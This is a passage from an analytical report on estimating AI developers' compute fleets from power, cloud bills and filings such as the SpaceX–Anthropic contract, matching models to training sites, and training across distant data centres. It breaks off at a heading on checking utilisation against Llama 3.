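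OpenAI's cloud spending gives a second estimate of its fleet. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing a year's spending by the price of renting one H100e for a year gives the average fleet for that year. To get the fleet at the end of the year, Epoch AI estimates how fast OpenAI was spending in December, and arrives at 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

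If OpenAI's spending grew at a steady rate over both years, it would have reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. A fleet of 1.64 million H100e would then have cost about $1.70 per H100e-hour. At that price, the 2025 total of $16.3 billion would pay for only 1.1 million H100e, so ignoring growth would make the fleet estimate a third lower.

The two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%, which is good evidence for both because one is based on power and the other on the cloud bill. The estimates for a year earlier differ more, at 506,000 H100e from the cloud bill and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power estimates because they need fewer assumptions. A gap of about 30% is probably more typical than 6%, because the intervals are wide.

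Both estimates probably exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Those chips could add as much as 25%.

### Anthropic's fleet

Nobody has published Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2024, so the cloud bill is the main evidence. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Steady growth between those totals would put spending at about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI uses a lower figure, $3.58 billion, because it thinks spending probably grew faster later in 2025 and so was lower at the start of the year.

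It assumes a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. One-year rentals of H100s cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper Google and Amazon chips. With 8,760 hours in a year:

$1.95 × 8,760 ≈ $17,100 per H100e per year

$3.58 billion ÷ $17,100 ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000, and uncertainty about price alone accounts for much of its width. The estimate would be about 272,000 at $1.50 an hour and about 163,000 at $2.50.

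OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI allows for 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips. It estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

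Anthropic had almost 75% of OpenAI's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with its cloud bill for the year, which was only 42% of OpenAI's.

If Anthropic's spending grew steadily, it reached about $10.7 billion a year by the end of 2025. That is about $1.03 an hour for each of 1.19 million H100e, compared with the $1.70 implied for OpenAI. At $1.70, Anthropic would have had about 720,000 H100e, which is below the interval from the power figure.

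Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the gap. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so that little of the cost appeared in the 2025 total. The chips it uses may be much cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. The two figures may also use different accounting. The first two explanations probably account for most of the gap, since Project Rainier grew quickly in late 2025 and runs on Amazon's own chips.

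Site evidence partly supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Amazon's Indiana campus held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2, and that a campus in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, held about 200,000. Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips, so a total above 1 million is plausible. But the Indiana estimate implies 700,000 chips, while Amazon still gave half a million for all of Rainier in April 2026. Using Amazon's number would make the total easier to reconcile with the cloud bill.

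### Reading the SpaceX contract

Rental contracts between developers and cloud companies are usually secret. One became partly public in 2026 because SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI and its Colossus data centers, had to describe its business to investors as it prepared to sell shares.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, describes agreements that SpaceX signed with Anthropic in May. These are the main terms:

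- Anthropic gets about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across Colossus and Colossus II, along with ordinary processors, storage and networking.
- It pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.
- It pays a reduced fee in May and June 2026, while SpaceX is still handing over the capacity.
- After the first three months, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

A month has about 730 hours on average, so the price is:

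325,000 GPUs × 730 hours ≈ 237 million GPU-hours

$1.25 billion ÷ 237 million ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

To compare this with market prices, we need the mix of chips, which that passage of the filing doesn't give. Anthropic said it was taking all of Colossus 1, which has about 230,000 GPUs, or 276,000 H100e. The other 95,000 or so would be at Colossus II. If those are all Blackwell GPUs, they add about 240,000 H100e, which brings the total to about 516,000 H100e and the price to $3.32 per H100e-hour.

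An analyst who knew only the monthly payment would have had to assume a price. This table shows how many chips $1.25 billion a month would have implied:

| Assumed price per H100e-hour | Implied capacity |
|---|---|
| $1.30 (low end for long contracts, August 2025) | 1,317,000 H100e |
| $1.60 (high end for long contracts, August 2025) | 1,070,000 H100e |
| $2.08 (the high end plus 30%) | 823,000 H100e |
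| $3.32 (derived from the filing) | 516,000 H100e |

The third row allows for the roughly 30% rise in GPU rental prices that Epoch AI reported for early 2026, but its guess is still 60% too high. The guess in the first row would mean that Anthropic had nearly all of the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI later estimated for the two Colossus sites combined, even though SpaceX was training Grok 5 at one of them.

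Epoch AI suspected in May that Anthropic was paying a large premium. The contract offers some reasons for one, since the chips were available almost immediately, Anthropic could leave after about six months, and the fee covers more than GPUs. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's later prospectus, which says short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year commitments.

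Because of the exit clause, the contract's full value is weak evidence about Anthropic's fleet in 2028. Multiplying the fee by the full term gives around $45 billion, but under the June terms either company could have left by early November 2026, after Anthropic had paid at most $7.5 billion.

The version of a filing also matters. In SpaceX's original filing of 20 May, the same passage (quoted in Willison, 2026) had no GPU count and allowed either company to give 90 days' notice without waiting three months. Anthropic's first announcement, on 6 May, mentioned only Colossus 1 and its "over 220,000" GPUs. An analyst who combined that number with the monthly fee would have calculated $7.78 per GPU-hour, almost 50% too high.

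By October the terms had changed again. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion. Neither company could give notice on one agreement until January 2027, or on the other until March 2027.

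At the June price, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.28 million H100e, but the price may well have risen since. Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. If these are Blackwells, Google's price is about $4.53 per H100e-hour, over a third more than the June price, although both contracts are with SpaceX and from the same year. At Google's price, Anthropic's payment would rent about 940,000 H100e.

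SpaceX's report for the third quarter of 2026 provides a check on the payments. It lists a "Customer B" that accounted for 34.5% of the company's $14.6 billion revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. The monthly amount is between the June and October rates, as expected if SpaceX was still adding capacity.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

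Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of its share sale. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the filing lists AMD GPUs alongside Anthropic's Trainium, Google and Nvidia chips and describes software that assigns work to the different chips.

Quarterly costs are the most useful figures because they cover capacity Anthropic has already received. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it cost $9.86 billion, including $5.0 billion for short-term capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Customer B paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the same quarter, although neither company's filing connects the two figures.

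These numbers allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's average fleet over the third quarter, which had 2,208 hours. Suppose the short-term capacity cost $3.32 per H100e-hour, as in the June contract, and the rest cost $1.30 to $1.60:

$5.0 billion ÷ (2,208 × $3.32) ≈ 0.68 million H100e

$4.86 billion ÷ (2,208 × $1.30 to $1.60) ≈ 1.4 to 1.7 million H100e

The total is about 2.1 to 2.4 million H100e, roughly double the estimate for the end of 2025. Applying the long-contract price to the whole bill would have given 2.8 to 3.4 million. The estimate is still uncertain. If Anthropic pays only $1.03 an hour on its long contracts, as the 2025 figures seem to imply, the total would be about 2.8 million. The reported cost may also include infrastructure other than chips.

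The largest numbers in Anthropic's prospectus are the least useful for estimating its current fleet because most of the spending falls in later years. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, but pays only as the capacity arrives. In a slightly earlier version of the filing, Anthropic classed $213.8 billion of the commitments as conditional or open to termination, for example because a supplier still had to find financing.

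Anthropic's spending on its own equipment is just as misleading in the other direction. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, less than it paid for compute in an average two-week period of the second quarter.

Publicly disclosed contracts are also an unrepresentative sample. Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google and Amazon, Anthropic's two largest suppliers, include its business in their filings only as part of much larger totals. The smaller SpaceX deal had its own paragraph. An analyst who added up only the named contracts would have missed most of Anthropic's capacity.

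### Estimates that share a source

Epoch AI has published estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. They rest on quite different evidence:

| Developer | H100e (90% interval) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's chip purchases and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | A competitor's memo |
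| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta's chip purchases and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Estimates of its sites |

SpaceXAI's total has the narrowest interval, but it can't be used to check an estimate of the Colossus sites, because about 554,000 H100e of it is Epoch AI's own estimate for Colossus. The rest is a small allowance for rented chips and other sites. The two numbers would agree even if the site estimate were wrong.

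A circular check can be harder to spot when the two estimates share only one input. For Anthropic, Epoch AI bases the Trainium share of the fleet on its estimate of the Indiana site. It then checks that share against Amazon's statement that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI converts that count to 1.2 GW using a power figure from its data center research, and an error in that figure would affect both sides of the comparison. Such an error would matter little here, because the fleet estimate barely depends on the Trainium share.

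Epoch AI infers the chips at many sites from the owner's purchases, so adding up the H100e at Google's sites is a poor test of how many TPUs Google owns. The power at those sites is still separate evidence if it is estimated from cooling equipment.

The practical remedy is to trace each figure to the document or photograph it first came from and check whether any two share a source. OpenAI's gigawatt figures and its reported cloud bill are reasonably independent by this test. So are SpaceX's revenue from Customer B and Anthropic's short-term compute costs, because the two companies recorded them separately.

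### A fleet is larger than any one cluster

Even an exact estimate of a company's fleet doesn't show where the chips are or how they are used. In 2025, OpenAI used its chips about equally for research and for serving users. At the end of that year, at most two of the eight buildings at Abilene were running, with a total of about 253,000 H100e, or 15% of OpenAI's estimated fleet. The rest of the fleet was spread over other sites belonging to several cloud companies.

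The SpaceX contract specifies 325,000 GPUs at two named sites, an unusually exact figure, but it would be a mistake to treat them all as a training cluster. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use them mainly to answer Claude subscribers' requests.

Meta's disclosures help show how much larger a company's fleet can be than the cluster behind one training run. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned the equivalent of over 700,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Its largest announced cluster had 100,000 H100s, about 15% of the total. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s, less than 5% of the fleet.

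## Matching a model to the machines that trained it

An analyst can't tell whose model a site's chips trained from the number of chips alone. The chips' owner often leases them to another company, and the lease is often secret.

### Who is at the site

Up to four companies can be involved in one site. One owns the building, another may run it, a third owns the chips, and a fourth rents the chips to train or run its models. Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville, Georgia, involves at least three. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, QTS built it, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI is likely one of the users.

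Sources can disagree even about basic facts such as who owns and uses a site. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists AI XPV Platform as the owner of the Lake Mariner site in New York and Anthropic as its user. Another Epoch AI dataset lists the cloud company Fluidstack as the owner and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as the users.

Epoch AI's main database records the chip owner and the user separately, and labels each entry "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It lists an owner for 86 of the 96 sites but a user for only 71, and some of those user entries are speculative.

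A site's user can also change. Epoch AI's data on record-setting sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 from 2024 onwards, although Anthropic only began renting it in May 2026. The user column probably gives the current user. An analyst who read it as a history would wrongly attribute xAI's earlier use of the cluster to Anthropic.

### Four tests for a candidate site

Analysts can check a candidate site against a model by asking:

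1. Do the companies, their contracts or news reports name the model's developer as a user of the site?
2. Was the site running when training probably began?
3. Does the site have the type of chip that the developer says it used?
4. Were the developer's other sites too small for the run?

Answering the second question means subtracting testing time and then training time from the release date. Suppose Anthropic released a model at the end of September 2025, after three months of training and one month of testing. Training would have started at the end of May. Epoch AI estimates that the first buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle campus opened on 23 June, so training would have had to start somewhere else. If training took only two months, it would have started at the end of June, and New Carlisle would be possible.

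Outsiders rarely know these durations to within a month, and developers can misjudge them too. In a discussion transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff recalled that the expected finishing date on their status tracker kept moving, from something like two years away to something more tangible. Site opening dates are also estimates. For some buildings at New Carlisle, Epoch AI assumes the chips start running five months after workers finish the roof.

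Developers sometimes publish dates that help show when a model was trained. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the model's pretraining data ran up to January 2025, so pretraining can't have finished before then.

Comparing a model's chip type with a site's is only useful if the analyst has independent evidence of the chips at the site. If an analyst assumes that a Google site holds TPUs because Google owns it, finding that Google trained its model on TPUs adds nothing. Epoch AI's records help because they mark whether each chip type came from a company's disclosure or an estimate. The comparison also rules out few sites for Anthropic, which trains on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips.

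The question about size is the hardest to answer because it requires a rough idea of how large the run was and a complete list of the developer's sites, which outsiders don't have.

### Applying the tests to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is a good model to try this on, because we know that OpenAI trained it entirely on GB200 hardware and released it in February 2026. If testing took one month and training took three, training began around October 2025. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user of these sites, which were open by mid-2026:

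| Site | Running by | Capacity at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Goodyear | January 2025 | 210,000 H100e |
| Microsoft Project Osmium | March 2025 | 150,000 H100e |
| Abilene | September 2025 | 253,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | October 2025 | 388,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | April 2026 | None |

The dates rule out Fairwater Wisconsin. The chip type favours Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, where companies have disclosed GB200s. Goodyear and Project Osmium received their first chips earlier and may hold at least some older ones.

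Size alone doesn't identify the site. If the run needed about 100,000 H100e, roughly what xAI used for Grok 4, any of the four remaining sites was big enough. If it needed 300,000, only Fairwater Atlanta was big enough, and only if OpenAI had most of the site to itself. Abilene had only half the capacity in the table for most of the likely training period, because its second building didn't open until 24 December.

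The model may also have trained at a site that isn't in the table. The four sites together had about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Microsoft was probably using part of that. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's whole fleet at 1.74 million H100e, so at least 40% of it was somewhere else.

### How often matching works

Pilz and colleagues took the 25 largest training runs known as of March 2025 and checked whether their dataset of AI supercomputers contained a system that could have carried out each one. They found a confirmed or plausible system for 12 of the 25.

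The 12 are weaker evidence than they appear. Three of the systems were in the dataset only because of reports about the training run, so finding them there is not an independent test. Another three fit the description of the run, but without confirmation. For example, an Nvidia cluster hosted by CoreWeave seemed to match what was public about Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Of the remaining six, three are versions of Meta's Llama 3, which Pilz and colleagues could only narrow down to two possible clusters.

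They found no match for any of the three Claude models on the list. The dataset included several Google systems, but they thought none was likely to have trained Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of this is because the dataset left out most of the world's capacity at the time. Coverage has improved a lot since then, but more complete data on sites doesn't reveal who is renting them.

### New Carlisle, a site with one main tenant

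Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, is close to the best case for matching a model to the machines that trained it. Many reports say Amazon is building it for Anthropic, so Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the "sole or predominant user". Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) adds that Anthropic was using the cluster partly for training.

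The dates are also unusually good. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives this timeline:

| Estimated opening | Buildings running | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 1–7 | 300,000 H100e |
| 23 December 2025 | 1–11 | 471,000 H100e |
| 23 March 2026 | 1–16 | 686,000 H100e |
| 19 October 2026 | 1–18 | 818,000 H100e |

In October 2025 the head of AWS said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. This fits the first row, since 300,000 H100e is about 457,000 Trainium2 chips. It is harder to reconcile with the report that Project Rainier was spread over three states, because Amazon gave nearly the same number for all of Rainier that month. Either Amazon's count left out the other states or those states had very few chips.

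The timeline rules out New Carlisle for every Claude model released before summer 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was on Pilz and colleagues' list by March 2025. For a model released in spring 2026, New Carlisle is the most likely single site because Anthropic was its main user, the site was running in time, and it had over twice the capacity of the next largest site that Epoch AI associates with Anthropic.

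This is still far from proof, because New Carlisle had about 40% of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, and Anthropic could have trained the model on Google's TPUs instead.

The next largest site is an Amazon campus in Canton, Mississippi, with about 214,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips. Anthropic's use of it is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* labels that use "speculative", while Epoch AI's study of developers' fleets calls it likely and cites an industry analyst. The site has the same owner and type of chip as New Carlisle, and the main difference is that fewer people have reported who the customer is.

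### Fairwater Atlanta, a shared site

Fairwater Atlanta has more computing capacity than New Carlisle had until recently, but it's much less useful for identifying the cluster behind a model because Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users. Its first two buildings opened in October 2025 with 388,000 H100e, and two more brought it to 769,000 in June 2026.

Other developers may share the site with OpenAI. Herrera (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the French developer Mistral, xAI and Microsoft's own model developers would use it. He described OpenAI as one of the largest customers of the Fairwater network but gave no percentages. If OpenAI's share were between a quarter and three quarters, it would have had between 97,000 and 291,000 H100e there at the end of 2025.

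None of the four tests helps narrow this range. Every tenant started using the site after the same opening date, and Microsoft could give all of them the same GB200s. A better source would be a contract or a financial filing that gives one customer's capacity at the site, like the SpaceX filing for Colossus.

Epoch AI also saw two new buildings on the campus in May 2026 and doesn't know whether Microsoft will be their tenant.

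### Google, an owner with many similar sites

Google owns its chips and develops its own models, but its training runs are hard to match to a site because it has so many. By the end of 2025, at least 11 of the Google sites that Epoch AI tracks were running. Eight had between 47,000 and 92,000 H100e each, and the largest, in New Albany, Ohio, had about 210,000.

The tenant test doesn't distinguish between these sites, because they all belong to Google. DeepMind also has only about half of Google's running chips, so any one site may be doing other work. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative" and estimates that the site holds four types of TPU.

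Dates and chip types narrow the list a little. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on TPUv5p chips, so a site that opened with only newer TPUs can't have been involved. But Omaha and at least four other sites were open by the end of January 2025, and Google could have installed TPUv5p chips at any of them. Epoch AI's list of 11 sites also covers less than a third of the capacity Google was running at the end of 2025, so the right site may not be on it.

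In Google's case the question itself may be wrong, because Google has said that it trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data center.

### How distant sites train one model

Suppose two sites are training a model together. In the usual method, each holds a full copy of the model, and they repeat these steps:

1. Each site runs a different batch of text through its copy and works out how the parameters should change. Engineers call these changes gradients.
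2. The sites send each other their gradients and average them.
3. Both sites apply the same average, so the two copies stay identical.
4. Both move on to the next batch.

This is synchronous data parallelism, in which no worker starts the next batch until all workers have updated. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) recommends staying as close to synchronous training as possible.

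Chips within a site usually divide the model as well, because it is too large for one chip. They constantly pass partial results to each other, which requires very fast links. Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes splitting the model among the chips within each "SuperPod" of 4,096 TPUs and splitting the data between SuperPods, some of which were in different data centers. Only the gradients had to travel between SuperPods.

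A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of gradients, or 16 terabits. If two sites have 20 seconds to exchange them, each has to send 0.8 terabits per second, well within the tens of terabits per second that one pair of optical fibres can carry.

Extra bandwidth doesn't shorten the time a signal takes to travel between sites. Light travels through ordinary fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km and 10 milliseconds to make the round trip. This delay hardly matters if the sites exchange everything once every 20 seconds, but it matters a great deal if they send the gradients in small pieces and wait for a reply to each one. A model with 175 billion parameters has 350 gigabytes of gradients, or 3,500 pieces of 100 megabytes, so waiting 10 milliseconds for each reply would add 35 seconds to every step.

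Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, simulated training across two data centers with up to 8,192 GPUs in total. When the sites were less than 10 km apart, the GPUs could do nearly all their communication while they calculated. At 1,000 km, training a model with 175 billion parameters on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller version of the simulation improved the overlap between communication and calculation by less than 1%.

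A simulation study by researchers at Corning, which makes optical fibre, concluded that 10 to 100 km is the best distance between two AI clusters. That result depends on the sites synchronising after each layer of the model, which is much more often than necessary. The paper recommends a new type of fibre that cuts the slowdown at 1,000 km to about 17-fold. The simulation is better evidence that inefficient communication slows training than that long distances are impractical. Larger models slowed down less, because each step leaves more time for communication.

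Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is more optimistic. It concludes that a 10 GW training run across 23 sites beside existing gas power plants, connected by 4,800 km of fibre, would be technically feasible. The largest site today has about 1 GW of IT power.

The site with the least memory also limits the model's size, because each site holds a full copy of the model. *FoMoE* (2026) points out this limit and proposes storing different parts of the model at different sites instead. Every site also has to wait for the slowest one, so a single fault can leave hundreds of thousands of chips idle.

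Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Some chips generate attempts at tasks, and others use the scored attempts to update the model, so the two groups mainly need to exchange the attempts and new copies of the parameters. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test that updated the model in one data center and generated attempts in another. Each GPU generating attempts waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters during a 68-second training step, and a better transfer method then hid most of that delay. A model could therefore be pretrained on one cluster and do much of its reinforcement learning on spare chips elsewhere, which would leave two clusters to identify.

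### Why developers spread their runs

Companies spread training across sites mainly because one location often can't supply enough power soon enough. Microsoft says it put its second Fairwater site so far from the first because of land and power. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the sites are roughly 700 miles apart and that the distance lets Microsoft draw on separate power sources without exhausting the supply in one place. Sometimes the law also prevents a company from moving training data out of a particular location.

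Sometimes none of a developer's clusters is large enough for the training run. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said of GPT-4.5 that the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to use several.

### What the developers have disclosed

Google has been the clearest about which machines trained its models. In 2023 it said it had trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs in multiple data centers, and in 2025 it said the same of Gemini 2.5, which used several groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) repeated this and reported that 93% of the time went to effective training progress. Google attributed the other 7% to hardware failures and recovering from them, which suggests that the distance between data centers slowed the run only slightly.

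Google hasn't disclosed how many sites took part in training the first Gemini model or how far apart they were, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* noted. Some may have been close together, since SemiAnalysis found that Google's sites at Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles from each other and that Google was upgrading sites in the region with high-bandwidth fibre. Two "data centers" could even be two buildings on one campus.

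The Gemini 2.5 run may also have used less than a single site's capacity. A TPUv5p peaks at 459 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 0.23 H100e, so a group of 8,960 has about 2,100 H100e. Twenty groups would be 42,000 H100e, less than half of Omaha's capacity at the time.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-4.5 are vaguer. *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions training on Microsoft "supercomputers", in the plural. Tootoonchian's "multicluster training" could mean clusters in different states or in neighbouring halls. Techzine reported that OpenAI used multiple data centers simultaneously and that, as far as it knew, this was unique among language models, although Google had disclosed the same practice over a year earlier.

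Microsoft has described its network in more detail than it has any particular training run. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that dedicated fibre connects the Fairwater sites so that they can train one model together, and that the company has 120,000 miles of this fibre. Microsoft announced the network in November 2025, but Epoch AI's data shows no capacity running at the Wisconsin site until April 2026. If that's right, no model released before then could have been trained across both sites.

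In *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) made the even larger claim that Google's new network can connect 134,000 of its latest TPUs in one data center, and more than a million across several sites, into one training cluster. The claim is about what the network can do, and Google didn't name any model trained on such a cluster.

### The largest site is no longer a ceiling

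Because a training run can span several sites, the capacity of a developer's largest site doesn't set an upper limit on the run's compute. If every run had to fit at one site, an analyst could multiply the largest site's capacity by a generous training time and be fairly sure that the true figure was lower.

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, for example, had 769,000 H100e in Atlanta and 446,000 in Wisconsin by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Together they had about 1.2 million, more than Colossus 2, the largest single site in the world. Google's three neighbouring sites in Iowa and Nebraska had about 260,000 H100e between them at the end of 2025, nearly three times the capacity of any one of them.

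The safe upper limit on the hardware behind a run is now the developer's whole fleet. For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, this raises the limit from about 210,000 H100e at New Albany to the estimated 1.58 million that DeepMind used across all of Google's sites, or 7.5 times as much. Any one run probably used far less.

Evidence of fast links between sites can bring the limit back down. Microsoft has announced its network, and Epoch AI records which sites belong to it. Few companies disclose this much, and fibre cables are much harder to find on satellite images than cooling towers.

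## From a cluster's capacity to the compute of one run

An estimate of a site's or fleet's capacity leaves three terms of the formula unknown: the share of the chips used for the run, their utilisation and the run's duration. Outsiders usually take these values from the few runs that developers have described in detail.

### How many of the chips worked on the run

A developer uses its chips for more than training its next model. It also uses them to answer users, test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic text for later training, and train models it never releases. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion, respectively.

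Final training runs take only a small part of the R&D money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that part for OpenAI and for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For the Chinese companies they worked in four steps:

1. Take the company's spending on R&D compute over a year.
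2. List the models it released over the year starting one quarter later, because a company pays for training some months before it releases the result.
3. Estimate the operations in each model's final run and convert them into a cost.
4. Divide the total cost of the final runs by the R&D spending.

The third step runs the hardware formula backwards. Suppose a final run took 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour:

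10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.25 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 11.2 million GPU-hours

11.2 million × $2 ≈ $22 million

Denain and Wu didn't know the utilisation or the price, so they tried 50,000 random combinations, mostly with 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. These are their results:

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
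| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for OpenAI's spending come from documents it gave investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents also list $1 billion of research compute as one instalment of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. If OpenAI spread it over four years, R&D spending would be $7 billion and the share would fall to about 7%.

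MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it rented, and it also owns some machines, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

Denain and Wu also point out that final runs' share of spending can differ from their share of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between tests and some jobs fail. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% utilisation and the rest of its R&D only 15%, the final runs would account for about 17% of the operations.

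None of these corrections brings a final run close to half of R&D compute, so the main finding is fairly safe. The exact percentages are much less certain. Only OpenAI was at the frontier.

The formula needs the share of chips that were busy during the run, so 10%, which is a share of a whole year's spending, is the wrong input. A developer with 100,000 chips could use 10% of a year's chip time by giving all of them to one run for 36 days, or by giving it 40,000 of them for three months. The correct share is 100% in the first case and 40% in the second. In the second case, an analyst who assumed 10% would get a quarter of the true compute.

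There are few published figures for the share of a cluster that one training run uses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a cluster of 24,000 H100s in one building and says the largest Llama 3 model used at most 16,000 of them, or two thirds. Anthropic has reportedly paused some training runs during the day to use the same chips for answering users, and a single percentage can't describe a share that changes like this well.

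Some of the capacity in a fleet estimate may not be available for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic may be unable to move those chips to research.

### Why chips fall short of their peak speed

Several things lower utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves:

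- Chips that each hold a piece of the model regularly wait for results from the others. In Meta's cluster, groups of 3,072 GPUs could communicate at full speed, but the links between groups had only a seventh of that capacity.
- A chip can often multiply numbers faster than its memory supplies them. If the memory fills up, the software may discard some intermediate results and calculate them again later, and this repeated work doesn't count towards utilisation.
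- Every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Meta found that one slow machine could hold back thousands of GPUs, and that hot afternoons alone cut training speed by 1 to 2%. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which background tasks and network problems slowed training by about 35% on average.
- When a GPU fails, the whole job may have to restart from its last saved copy.

Published utilisation figures vary with the model and the number of chips. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates about 49% for an early Llama model with 65 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 2,048 A100s. For the largest Llama 3 model, Meta reported 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Utilisation fell to 38% when the model trained on very long passages of text.

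Outside estimates of utilisation usually start from rules of thumb. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, while Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50% as typical. Denain and Wu used a lower range for the Chinese companies because the H800 has slower links between chips. These rules rest on a small sample. When Epoch AI analysed what had driven the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

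### Checking utilisation against Llama 3

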